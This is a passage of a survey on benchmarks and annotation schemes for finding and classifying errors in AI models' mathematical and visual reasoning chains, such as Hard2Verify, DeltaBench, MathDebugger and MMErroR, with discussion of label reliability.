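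In October 2025, Pandit, Xu and colleagues released a harder successor, *Hard2Verify*. They collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad problems. By their count, 78.5% of the solutions answer open-ended questions, such as requests for a proof, compared with 10.3% in ProcessBench. An annotator took 90 minutes on average to grade a solution. Three rounds of review then resolved disagreements, so Hard2Verify could keep the kind of disputed cases that ProcessBench discarded.

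The annotators followed a stricter rule than in ProcessBench and labelled every step. A step that builds on an earlier error is wrong, even if its own logic is sound. If a proof omits a case it needs to cover, no step contains the mistake, so annotators mark the concluding step as wrong. The "first error" is then at the end only by convention, and a model that marks the step where the proof divides into cases gets no credit.

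The next table compares the most difficult part of ProcessBench with Hard2Verify.

| Test | Model | Correct solutions accepted | First errors located | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, Omni-MATH part | o1-mini | 91.7% | 74.8% | 82.4 |
| ProcessBench, Omni-MATH part | GPT-4o | 65.6% | 45.2% | 53.5 |
| ProcessBench, Omni-MATH part | Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 28.2% | 43.0 |
| Hard2Verify | GPT-5 | 78.6% | 62.7% | 69.7 |
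| Hard2Verify | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.4% | 52.5% | 52.5 |
| Hard2Verify | Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.0% | 25.9% | 39.3 |
| Hard2Verify | Llama 3.3 70B | 97.6% | 1.3% | 2.5 |

Llama 3.3 accepted almost everything on Hard2Verify, the usual failing of the weaker models. The largest Qwen2.5-Math-PRM model scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Pandit and colleagues describe this as worse than random guessing, for which they assume a score of 50. That baseline doesn't suit the task, because solutions have about nine steps on average and a model guessing at random would rarely pick the first wrong step.

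GPT-5's F1 rose from 69.7 to 75.7 when it had to judge every step and the researchers took the first one it rejected as its answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro also improved, from 52.5 to 62.8, but some weaker models did worse. GPT-5 was better at detecting errors than at locating them. With this method, it rejected at least one step in 94% of the flawed solutions, but its scores imply that it correctly located the first error in only 68%. So in about a quarter of the flawed solutions, it noticed a problem but named the wrong step.

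These results date from 2025, and newer models would probably score higher, but more recent evidence suggests that detecting errors in difficult proofs still isn't trivial for strong models. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 judged whole proofs at a very high reasoning setting. It accepted 112 invalid proofs and rejected 95 valid ones, and the rejections were nearly always because it was too strict. A smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones.

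### When the model takes the error back

The main objection to first-error labels is that a reasoning model may correct its own mistake a few steps later. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that labelling only up to the first error made sense for models that wrote short solutions and rarely reconsidered them. Newer models write long chains in which right and wrong steps alternate.

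They illustrate this with a chain of 11 steps. The problem gives the distances and times of five runners and asks who had the second highest average speed. In step 5, the model divides 4 by 2.5 to get Briana's speed and writes 0.625 instead of 1.6. It ranks the runners using that number in step 6 and confirms the ranking in step 7. In step 8, it rechecks the calculations but divides 2.5 by 4, gets 0.625 again and declares everything correct. It doesn't correct the speed to 1.6 until step 9, when it also moves Briana into second place. Steps 10 and 11 repeat the correct answer.

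Yang and colleagues use two rules to label the steps after an error. Under error propagation, a step is wrong if it builds on an earlier error without correcting it or trying a new approach. Under error cessation, a step is right if it corrects the error or starts a new, error-free approach. The table shows how their labels differ from two older conventions.

| Convention | Steps 1–4 | Step 5 | Steps 6–8 | Steps 9–11 |
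|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error | Right | Wrong | No label | No label |
| Everything after the first error is wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Propagation and cessation | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

The middle convention is common. *AutoPRM* (2024) applies it after the first significant error, meaning a step with incorrect reasoning or one the solver would have to revise to reach the right solution. *LeanPRM* (2026) applies it to proofs, where it fits better because a false step makes a finished proof fail but may do no harm in rough working. *VersaPRM* (2025) is closer to Yang and colleagues, since its guidelines let a good step correct an earlier mistake.

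These differences also affect how researchers score models. *LeanPRM* tells its models to reject every step after the first error. PRMBench, another benchmark, normally marks only the erroneous steps themselves as wrong, so models that followed the instruction would lose points. *LeanPRM* therefore scores them on PRMBench only by whether they find the first error.

The runner example has a first error, in step 5, but no unretracted error. A chain can also have both, in different steps. Suppose a model multiplies incorrectly in step 3, fixes the mistake in step 4, then misreads a condition in step 9 and never notices. The first error is in step 3, but the first unretracted error is in step 9, and it makes the answer wrong. The first unretracted error is close to what *InT* calls the first critical error.

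Both claims about first errors depend on this distinction. If researchers classify the chain by its first error, they record a calculation slip, although better arithmetic wouldn't have made the answer correct. A model that easily retracts its slips but rarely notices a misreading would then seem to be held back by arithmetic. Telling the model that it went wrong in step 3 would send it back to a mistake it has already fixed. For long chains, the first unretracted error better indicates what a second pass has to correct.

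The first unretracted error is probably harder to label, though, because the annotator has to read to the end and decide whether each later correction worked. In the runner example, an annotator looking for the first error can stop at step 3, but one looking for the first unretracted error has to see that the recheck in step 8 failed and the one in step 9 succeeded.

Yang and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 for this labeling and collected 1.7 million samples for training a reward model. Human annotators judged 96.3% of o1's labels to be correct, compared with 72.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% for GPT-4o. However, the annotators could see each model's label and explanation before they decided. Accepting a reasonable explanation is easier than arriving at the same label alone, so the 96.3% isn't comparable with the agreement between experts in ProcessBench. Yang and colleagues also instructed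 o1 to label the last step right if the final answer was right and wrong otherwise, so that label depends on the outcome and not on the reasoning.

Existing reward models had trouble with retracted errors. Yang and colleagues gave three of them two sets of solutions, all with the right final answer. In one set every step was correct, while in the other the solver had made an error and fixed it. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B judged 98% of the first set to be correct and 88% of the second. The figures were 93% and 59% for Skywork-PRM-7B, and 79% and 27% for Math-Shepherd. A reward model that has to pick out right answers shouldn't reject a solution over an error the solver has already fixed, but under ProcessBench's rule, pointing to that error is correct.

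The evidence that the extra labels improve a reward model is modest. Yang and colleagues trained one reward model on all the labels and another on the same solutions cut off at the first error, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. On 500 MATH problems, the model trained on all the labels picked a correct answer 79.2% of the time, and the other did so 78.0% of the time. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, they scored 23.3% and 20.0%, a difference of one problem. When the second model was given more shortened solutions, so that both had the same number of labels, it matched the first on MATH and got two fewer problems right on AIME. The main benefit of labelling past the first error may be that each solution supplies more training data.

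### DeltaBench and long chains

Yang and colleagues set out to train a reward model, while *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test, DeltaBench, built from 1,236 long chains by QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Fewer than half of the problems are in mathematics, and the rest cover programming, science and general reasoning. The chains average about 4,400 tokens (word fragments), too many for people to label paragraph by paragraph, so GPT-4 grouped the paragraphs into sections that each deal with one subtask. The average chain has 16 sections.

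DeltaBench's annotators labelled every section, including those after the first error. They recorded whether a section was useful, whether it contained an error and at which step, whether it began a new strategy, and whether it reflected on earlier work. Wang and colleagues list DeltaBench with ProcessBench as a test of finding the earliest error, but researchers can also use its labels to study what happened after that error. Three annotators and two reviewers worked on each chain. He and colleagues measured the annotators' consistency but did not report a figure.

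On average, 67.8% of the reflections in these chains failed to lead to the right answer. He and colleagues selected chains that were likely to contain errors, so failed reflections may be more common in DeltaBench than in the models' ordinary work. Retractions are frequent enough to complicate first-error labels, but models often reconsider without fixing anything.

GPT-4 Turbo did best at finding the errors. It identified the first error in 57.0% of the chains and at least one error in 69.2%, so in about one chain in eight it found a later error but missed the first. DeepSeek-R1's figures were 29.9% and 40.8%. Some of the reasoning models solved the problem instead of judging the solution as instructed, which may partly explain their low scores. DeltaBench's main score is also called F1, but He and colleagues calculate it from precision and recall over the sections, so GPT-4 Turbo's 40.8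 can't be compared with a ProcessBench score.

The models that wrote the chains differed in the errors they made. Calculation errors made up 17.9% of the errors by QwQ-32B-Preview but only 3.1% of those by DeepSeek-R1, whose most common problem was faulty reasoning, at 22.7%. These shares cover all errors in a chain, not only the first. Most of the models that judged the chains were best at recognising calculation errors and worst at recognising a poor choice of strategy. DeepSeek-V3, for example, scored 36 on calculation errors and 23 on strategy errors. If models have the same difficulty with their own chains, they may correct fewer strategy errors because they notice fewer of them.

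Models may also be worse at judging their own work. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own chains than on those of other models, and He and colleagues conclude that its ability to criticise itself is weak. But its errors may simply be harder to spot. In Hard2Verify, both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were worst at catching errors in Gemini's solutions, which may be because those errors are difficult for any model to find, and the same could be true of DeepSeek-R1's. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to compare how well R1 and other models of similar ability find the errors in the same R1 chains.

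## MathDebugger: getting annotators to agree on the kind of error

ProcessBench's annotators marked the first wrong step but didn't record what kind of mistake it was, because Zheng and colleagues considered classifying the mistakes intractable. *MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) asked annotators for the kind of mistake and measured how often they agreed.

Developers increasingly train language models on mathematics problems and solutions that other models have written. Liang and colleagues wanted to test whether models can find the mistakes in such material. Either the problem or the solution may be faulty, so their dataset covers both. It has 2,000 sound questions, 2,000 faulty ones, and 2,000 answers, of which 610 are wrong. The simple part comes from GSM8K and the challenging part from MATH.

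Liang and colleagues prompted models to write questions with particular defects and kept 500 of each type, so the mix of question errors reflects only their choice. The wrong answers are ordinary mistakes by Qwen2.5-72B and two smaller models.

### The categories and the tie-breaking rules

The table applies Liang and colleagues' categories to invented versions of the ticket problem. The last two columns show how well annotators agreed on each type.

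| Type | What is wrong | Ticket example | Kappa, simple | Kappa, challenging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question: expression | Ambiguous or ungrammatical wording, misused terms, or too much irrelevant detail | "They pay half", without saying who | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Question: lack of conditions | Missing information that the solver needs | No ticket price | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Question: contradictions | Conditions that conflict | Adults pay $12, children pay half, and a child's ticket costs $8 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
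| Question: unrealistic | A result or setting that makes no sense in the real world | Two and a half adults | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Answer: logic | A wrong method, or a missing case | The whole bill halved | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Answer: computing | A slip in arithmetic or algebra after a correct set-up | 3 × 6 = 16 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Answer: expression | Correct working, but an unclear or incomplete answer | "$24 and $18", without the total | 0.87 | 0.81 |

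The question types follow an order, much like Newman's stages. A question counts as lacking conditions only if its wording is clear, and as contradictory only if it also appears to contain all the necessary information. The answer type "expression" resembles Newman's encoding stage.

An annotator solves the problem first, then looks for the earliest error that invalidates the answer. If the first equation or expression is wrong, the answer has a logic error. If the set-up is right but a later calculation is wrong, the answer has a computing error. Liang and colleagues give the example of a solver who sets up an equation that violates a condition in the question, then evaluates 5 + 5 + 2 as 10. The annotator labels this a logic error and does not label the addition mistake separately.

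When an answer follows several branches, annotators mark the earliest violation in any of them, even if that branch contributes nothing to the final answer. Liang and colleagues leave out items with independent errors that annotators can't reliably put in order.

Under these rules, the solver who halved the whole bill made a logic error, and the one who wrote 3 × 6 = 16 made a computing error. Swapping the adults and children can get either label, depending on how much the solver writes down. The solver who did this began with 3 × 12 for the adults, which is the wrong expression, so the error is one of logic. If the solver had first written "adults × 12 + children × 6" and then put in 3 and 2, the formula would have been right, and the same misreading would have been a computing error, because the rules count mistakes in substituting numbers as computing errors.

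Answers have no category for misreading, so the swap and the halved bill can both count as logic errors. MathDebugger contains only text, so it doesn't cover a misread price board.

### How far the annotators agreed

Thirty graduate students in science and engineering labelled the data, with two working independently on each item, and ten experts then reviewed the labels. Candidates needed good university entrance marks in mathematics and had to have completed core undergraduate courses. Liang and colleagues discarded all the work of any annotator whose accuracy against the agreed labels fell below 90%. The labelling took two months and cost about $50,000, or roughly $8 per item.

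The agreement figures are Fleiss' kappa, which is calculated as

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the share of cases in which annotators agree and Pₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance. About half of the wrong answers contain logic errors. If two annotators only had to decide whether each wrong answer was a logic error or not, they would agree about 50% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.78 would then mean that they actually agreed about 89% of the time.

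Raw agreement can be high even when kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is much lower. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of models' errors on familiar puzzles, three annotators agreed with each other 91% of the time on average. That gives a kappa of about 0.81 if they found errors in half of the cases, but only 0.48 if they found errors in a tenth.

Liang and colleagues' annotators agreed about as well on the type of error as on whether the answer was wrong. For correctness, kappa was 0.87 on the simple answers and 0.76 on the challenging ones. Agreement fell most for computing errors, from 0.91 to 0.70. Perhaps a long derivation makes it harder to tell whether a wrong line is an algebra slip or a misconceived approach. The kappa of 0.87 for expression errors in simple answers is less certain because it comes from only 15 items.

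These results suggest that Zheng and colleagues were too pessimistic, at least about broad categories and fairly short answers. But the task was easier than sorting the errors in ProcessBench would have been. There were only three categories for answers, and two of them, logic and computing, accounted for 90% of the errors. In the pilot of the physics study, in which Yeadon and colleagues gave up on classifying errors by type, the two largest categories made up about three quarters of the errors. Liang and colleagues also kept only answers with at most one typical error type, and removing the least accurate annotators may have raised agreement further.

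Annotators can agree on the type of error without agreeing on the step. One may object to step 3 and another to step 5, and both may call what they found a logic error. Liang and colleagues don't report how often annotators chose the same step.

### One mistake under different schemes

Other researchers have classified errors differently, often because they wanted the labels for other purposes. One of the older schemes comes from *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a set of automatic scores for reasoning chains. Five experts rated chains, many of them written by GPT-3, for nine kinds of fault. Some of these, such as repetition, don't necessarily make the answer wrong.

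Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, studied whether a model fails differently when it reasons in a language other than English. Yari and Koto (2026), in *AMIR-GRPO*, compared a model's failures under two training methods. Yang and Li (2026), in *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning*, had models write wrong answers of a requested kind, as possible teaching material. Yang and colleagues, who wrote the rules for steps after a retracted error, trained their annotators with just two categories.

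| Scheme | Categories | Which error gets the label |
|---|---|---|
| Golovneva and colleagues | Grammar, factuality, hallucination, redundancy, repetition, missing step, coherency, commonsense, arithmetic | Any error in any step, and faults of the whole chain |
| Yang and colleagues | Operation, conceptual | None; the categories were for training annotators |
| Barua and colleagues | Problem comprehension, conceptual, reasoning, calculation, output generation | The most critical error |
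| Yari and Koto | Calculation, conceptual, reasoning, modelling, constraint, prompt misinterpretation, format, other | The first error from which the solution doesn't recover |
| Yang and Li | Mental typo, knowledge gap, misconception, wrong choice, structural blindness | The kind of error requested in advance |

The next table shows where three of the ticket errors would probably go under each scheme's definitions.

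| Scheme | Adults and children swapped | Whole bill halved | 3 × 6 = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Logic, or computing if a correct formula comes first | Logic | Computing |
| Golovneva and colleagues | Factuality | No clear match | Arithmetic |
| Yang and colleagues | Conceptual | Conceptual | Operation |
| Barua and colleagues | Problem comprehension | Reasoning | Calculation |
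| Yari and Koto | Prompt misinterpretation | Modelling | Calculation |
| Yang and Li | Mental typo | Structural blindness | Mental typo |

Most of the schemes have a category for bad arithmetic, so it is the easiest kind of error to compare between studies. The swap is much harder to compare. Barua and colleagues count it as a misreading, Yang and colleagues as a conceptual error, and Yang and Li as a careless slip, a category that covers both copying mistakes and bad arithmetic. The same answers could therefore make a model look weak in comprehension, concepts or care, depending on which scheme a researcher uses.

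Yang and Li's categories also depend on why the solver went wrong, which may not be clear from the written work. In one of their examples, a solver knows that the standard deviation is 5 and gives the variance as √5 instead of 5². They call this a misconception, but a solver who didn't know the formula could write the same line, and that would be a knowledge gap. Clements needed an interview to make a similar distinction when John put his fractions in the wrong order.

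### The first error or the most critical one

Barua and colleagues chose the single error that contributed most to the wrong answer, while Yari and Koto chose the earliest point at which the reasoning "irreversibly departs from a valid solution". Yari and Koto's criterion excludes slips that the model later corrects, much as *InT*'s definition of a critical error does.

One of Yari and Koto's examples shows how the two choices can lead to different types. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model has to find the largest possible imaginary part of a complex number z for which |1 + z + z²| = 4. It sensibly tries z = −½ + yi, but simplifies the expression incorrectly and gets the equation

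(¼ + y²)² + (y − ½)² = 16

It then states, "by trial and error or solving the quadratic", that the largest y is √15/2. The right value is √19/2.

The first error is the bad simplification, which is a calculation error. But √15/2 doesn't satisfy even the model's own wrong equation, because the left side comes to about 18. So the model made a second mistake by asserting a solution it hadn't worked out. An annotator looking for the most critical error could reasonably choose the second mistake and call it a reasoning error. Fixing only the simplification wouldn't be enough if the model guessed again.

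Annotators who look for the most critical error also skip mistakes that the model has retracted, but they have to make the judgement that Yeadon and colleagues avoided as less reliable.

Barua and colleagues' results also show why an error type's share of failures needs careful interpretation. They gave competition problems in nine languages to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which reasoned either in English or in the language of the problem. Reasoning errors made up 47.6% of its failures in English and 34.4% in the other languages, but it failed much more often in the other languages. Excluding responses in the wrong language, it made a reasoning error in roughly 23% of all attempts in English and 21% in the other languages. Reasoning errors made up a smaller share of failures in the other languages mainly because other failures, such as endless repetition, were more common.

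### When language models assign the labels

Barua and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro assign the error types. Native speakers reviewed 20 of its labels in each of four languages and found "high agreement", but the paper gives no figure. Nobody checked the labels in the other five languages. Yari and Koto had GPT-5 propose labels and people audit them, but they don't report how many labels the auditors changed.

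MathDebugger tests this more directly. Liang and colleagues gave models the 610 wrong answers, told them each was wrong, and asked for the type of error. Across both parts of the dataset, OpenAI's o3 chose the annotators' label 64% of the time and GPT-4o 58%. A model that always answered "logic" would have scored 52%. The most recent models in this test date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

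GPT-4o's result is also unreliable. In the main test it scored 59.5% on the simple answers and 57.5% on the challenging ones. When Liang and colleagues repeated the test three times on smaller samples, GPT-4o averaged 30.0% and 21.5%. They write that the repeat reproduced the main ranking, but GPT-4o scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B in the main test and lower in the repeat.

The models also had trouble telling whether an answer was wrong. GPT-4o judged 80.8% of the simple answers correctly, but 79.6% of the simple answers were right, so a model that accepted every answer would have done almost as well. o3 judged 72.0% correctly, which is worse than accepting every answer.

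Even a single model may classify the same error differently when asked again. In *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly sorted solutions with a single error into nine classes, and a model's choice for the same solution sometimes changed between attempts.

Models may be too lenient when they check their own work. In a pilot, Yang and Li had GPT-5 write 100 wrong answers, each with a requested type of error. They found that 18 did not match the request. GPT-5, acting as the judge, found only eight, so it missed at least ten of the 18. The problem was worst for structural blindness, where Yang and Li rejected half of the 20 answers and GPT-5 rejected four. The authors' judgements are not a firm standard either. In the main experiment, one author assigned all the labels, so there is no measure of agreement between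 people, and that author knew which type of error the model was supposed to produce.

More recent models have done better in a small test. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) sorted the errors models made on text shown as images into seven categories. On 50 errors, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 each agreed with the human labels with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.57. This is lower than any of the figures for human annotators in MathDebugger, but there were more categories. GPT-5.2 had also helped to develop the categories, which may have helped it apply them as intended.

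Asking narrower questions seems to help. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) first used one model to judge whole solutions, and its verdicts on 80 solutions agreed poorly with people's. The paper then used separate judges for the final answer and for each of four kinds of reasoning error, which reached an overall F1 of 0.93 on the same solutions. But each judge only had to decide whether one kind of error was present, whereas a study that gives each failed chain a single type also needs to know which error came first.

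### Does knowing the type help a model correct the error?

Liang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o correct the wrong answers, once with the annotators' label and once without it. Two annotators judged each correction, and an expert settled any disagreement.

| Error type | DeepSeek-R1, no label | DeepSeek-R1, with label | GPT-4o, no label | GPT-4o, with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 80.3% | 81.9% | 82.4% | 83.9% |
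| Computing | 71.2% | 73.0% | 66.4% | 68.2% |
| Expression | 96.5% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 99.0% |

The label raised the correction rate by less than two percentage points in every case. Among the answer types, Liang and colleagues found a statistically significant gain only for computing errors. Both models already had the information that the answer was wrong and could simply solve the problem again.

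The differences between error types are much larger. Without the label, GPT-4o corrected 82.4% of logic errors but only 66.4% of computing errors. *CyberCorrect*, by contrast, corrected arithmetic errors more often than logic gaps. The two results aren't directly comparable, because DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o were correcting other models' answers, not their own. Liang and colleagues also didn't compare problems of equal difficulty, so the computing errors may have come from problems with harder calculations.

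## MMErroR: when the first error is a misread image

MathDebugger leaves out errors like the misread price board in the ticket problem. The solver misread the price as $17 but reasoned validly from there, so someone who checks the working without the photograph would find no error. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can make this mistake on any problem with a diagram, chart or photograph.

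Researchers have to decide where perception ends and reasoning begins. *Lost in Perception* (2026) defines perception as correctly identifying the things in a diagram, their arrangement and the concepts they illustrate, and reasoning as combining these to reach an answer. Under this scheme, one misreading can cause several perception errors. A model might misidentify part of a diagram, explain the physics on that basis, and then calculate a wrong quantity. Labelling only the first error counts such a chain once.

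### Chains with exactly one error

*MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell which type of error a reasoning chain contains. The first version, released in January 2026, had 2,013 chains, and the July revision had 1,997. The problems come from five existing benchmarks and range from mathematics to biology. GPT-5 was given each problem with its correct answer, chose a type of error that could plausibly lead to a wrong answer, and wrote a chain containing only that error.

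| Type | Examples | Share of the January version |
|---|---|---|
| Visual perception | Reading "1.0" as "10", or confusing the heights of two bars | 28% |
| Knowledge deployment | Using a wrong scientific fact, or misapplying a formula | 48% |
| Question comprehension | Answering about Bob when the question is about Alice | about 12% |
| Reasoning | An invalid inference, or 3 + 4 + 5 = 11 | about 12% |

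The misread price board would be a visual perception error, and the swapped adults and children would be a question comprehension error. The halved bill and the bad multiplication would both be reasoning errors. The shares of these error types depend on GPT-5's choices and on later checks, so they don't measure how often models make each one.

Twenty experts, six of them professors, spent 23 days checking 10,000 chains in three rounds. Each surviving chain went to a different expert in each round. The experts rejected a chain if it was incoherent, if GPT-5 had assigned its error the wrong type, or if the error could plausibly belong to more than one type. This left 3,929 chains after the first round, 3,239 after the second and 3,148 after the third. Linguists then rated these for qualities such as coherence and clarity, which cut the set to 2,013.

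The 97.19% agreement that Shi, Xie and colleagues report is only the share of chains that passed the third round after passing the first two. The first round had rejected 61%. A pilot with 300 chains is a better measure of agreement. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.794, similar to many of MathDebugger's figures. The experts threw out ambiguous errors, so the types are probably easier to tell apart in MMErroR than in ordinary wrong answers.

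### Naming the type of error

MMErroR has two tasks. In error type classification, the model is told that the chain contains one error and has to name its type. In error presence detection, the model can also answer "no error". Neither task requires the model to locate the error, unlike *Where did the Reasoning Go Wrong?*, a set of visual puzzles in which the model has to find the first wrong step.

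In the table, the classification scores come from the January version and the detection scores from the July version.

| Model | Error type classification | Error presence detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.5% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 62.8% | 50.4% |
| Grok 4 | 60.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 49.4% | 36.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.4% | 18.1% |

Human experts scored between 76% and 90% on classification. Llama 4 Maverick scored below the 48% that a model would get by always answering "knowledge deployment", and Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct scored barely above it. The detection scores are lower because models accepted some faulty chains. But every chain in MMErroR is faulty, so the benchmark doesn't penalize a model for flagging errors too readily. ProcessBench avoids this problem by including correct solutions.

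Shi, Xie and colleagues show the results for each error type only in a chart, without giving the numbers. The overall scores depend mostly on knowledge errors and are weak evidence of how well a model recognises a misread image.

They also tested whether information about an error helps a model reach the right answer, using 200 of the problems.

| What the model received | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | Llama 4 Maverick |
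|---|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 81.0% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 73.0% |
| The problem and the wrong chain | 82.5% | 80.5% | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| The problem, the wrong chain and the location of the error | 84.0% | 82.0% | 82.5% | 75.5% |
| The problem, the wrong chain and the type of error | 90.5% | 89.5% | 84.5% | 76.5% |

Knowing the error's type helped the two strongest models more than knowing its step, by 13 problems for Gemini 3 Pro and 15 for GPT-5.2. In MathDebugger, the type label added less than two percentage points. The label might be more useful when there is a picture, because a model given the label "visual perception error" can recheck the image and keep the rest of the method. But the results aren't broken down by type, so the gain could equally come from knowledge errors. The models were also correcting GPT-5's chains rather than their own.

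### How often misreadings come first

An earlier dataset, *ERRORRADAR* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), contains 2,500 school mathematics problems, each with an image and the most common wrong answer pupils gave. Annotators worked out the steps that led to this answer, marked the first wrong one and gave it one of five types. Clements's objection applies here, since different mistakes can lead to the same wrong answer and nobody interviewed the pupils. Experienced educators scored below 70% both at finding the step and at naming its type. Both they and the models found naming the type harder.

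*MM-MATH* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of 5,929 middle-school problems with diagrams and classifies each failed solution by its first error, because that error often leads to the others. GPT-4V compared the solution with a reference answer, picked out the first error and classified it as a misread diagram, a reasoning error, a calculation error or misunderstood text. It failed to identify about 9% of errors correctly.

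One of GPT-4V's mistakes shows how this can distort the totals. A model correctly stated that two triangles were similar but then compared the wrong sides and wrongly claimed that another pair of triangles was similar. GPT-4V took the second mistake for the first error and called it a misread diagram. The first error, comparing the wrong sides, was arguably one of reasoning.

Two later studies also used language models to label failures. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined Vision-R1, a model trained to reason about images, and *From Seeing to Thinking* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined Qwen3-VL-8B.

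| Study | Whose wrong answers | Who labelled them | Misread images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | School pupils | Education experts | 15.8% |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and three other closed models | GPT-4V | about 57% |
| Tian and colleagues | Vision-R1 | GPT-5 | 55.2% |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.9% |

Misreadings appear to be much more common among models than among pupils, but the two groups worked on different problems, and Yan and colleagues kept only one wrong answer to each problem. The 86.9% is also hard to compare with the other figures because Wu and colleagues used Haiku specifically to look for perception errors. A chain that also contained faulty logic may still have counted as a misreading.

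Researchers can avoid some of these labelling problems by testing each ability separately. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) asks a model about the contents of an image, then gives it the same problem in words. If the model fails only the questions about the image, the paper counts the failure as a perception error. Some models pass both tests but still fail the original problem, which suggests that they have trouble combining perception and reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, reduced the number of problems on which models failed both tests. But on many of those problems, the models then passed both tests and still failed the original.

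### Whether models recover

Misreadings can be common without being hard to correct. *Sherlock* (Ding and Zhang, 2025) tested whether vision-language models recover from a wrong step. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, chose an influential step in the first half of a chain and made it wrong. Two vision-language models, LLaVA-CoT and VL-Rethinker, then continued from that step. Their accuracy fell to about 25%, roughly the level of guessing.

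Ding and Zhang also looked for words that suggest reconsideration, such as "wait", "however" or "check", after the altered step. On 1,000 problems from MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics with images, these words appeared in 104 of LLaVA-CoT's continuations and 94 of VL-Rethinker's. LLaVA-CoT got 28% of the problems where it used them right and VL-Rethinker got 64%, although the problems where VL-Rethinker used them may have been easier. A model can also correct an error without using any of these words.

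The altered step could contain any kind of error, so this experiment doesn't show whether misreadings are harder to correct than other mistakes. Asking the two models to revise their own complete answers didn't help much either, and sometimes made the answers worse. Ding and Zhang then trained a model to correct itself. A second pass raised its average score on eight benchmarks from 64.1 to 65.4.

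The paper's main example of a successful correction is an optical illusion in which the model has to say whether the left circle is smaller than the right one. On its first attempt, the model wrote that the circles were the same size, but then compared one of them with the entire right half of the image and answered "yes". On its second attempt, it answered "no". It had read the picture correctly the first time, so the error it corrected was in its reasoning.

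Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, came closer to testing misreadings. On problems about counting and the positions of objects, they started a model's reasoning with a false statement that pointed to a wrong answer. The accuracy of five open models fell substantially, but recovered somewhat when "but I think" followed the statement. Closed models, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were less affected. The researchers couldn't directly control how these models' reasoning started, so they instructed the models to begin with the false statement.

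In a separate test with misleading captions, the closed models often noticed that the caption and the image disagreed, but sometimes reinterpreted the image to fit the caption, for example by treating a cooler as a "bucket". A model may also reject an implausible statement from general knowledge, without looking at the image again. If it had read the ticket price as $1,700, it might reject that because tickets rarely cost so much, but general knowledge would not help it choose between $17 and $12.

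Open models also gave many right answers that contradicted their own written reasoning. A right answer is therefore weak evidence that the model looked at the picture again, or even that it corrected the false statement.

### Cannot see, or does not look again

A model may fail to correct a misreading because it can't make out the detail. In that case, it will probably misread the image again. Or it may be able to make out the detail but rely on what it has already written.

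Wu and colleagues provide evidence that some details are too hard for models to see. They collected questions that Qwen2.5-VL models answered wrongly from an image but correctly from a written caption. The models had no earlier reasoning to mislead them, so they must have gone wrong on the first look. In another example, a model rechecks the image while reasoning and makes the same mistake. This fits the finding in *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* that Qwen3-VL models repeatedly misread the same elements.

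Training on such questions seems to help. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B first on perception and then on reasoning, and its score on WeMath, a visual mathematics benchmark, rose from 50.9% to 56.1%. Some of this gain probably came from the reasoning stages rather than the perception training.

The best evidence that models don't look again comes from swapping the image. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) made 800 pairs of similar images for which the same question has different answers. After a model reasoned about one image, the researchers swapped in the other while adding a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again", then let the model continue. In a second version, a user asked the model in a separate message to check again.

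| Model | New image alone | After "let me check" | After a user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

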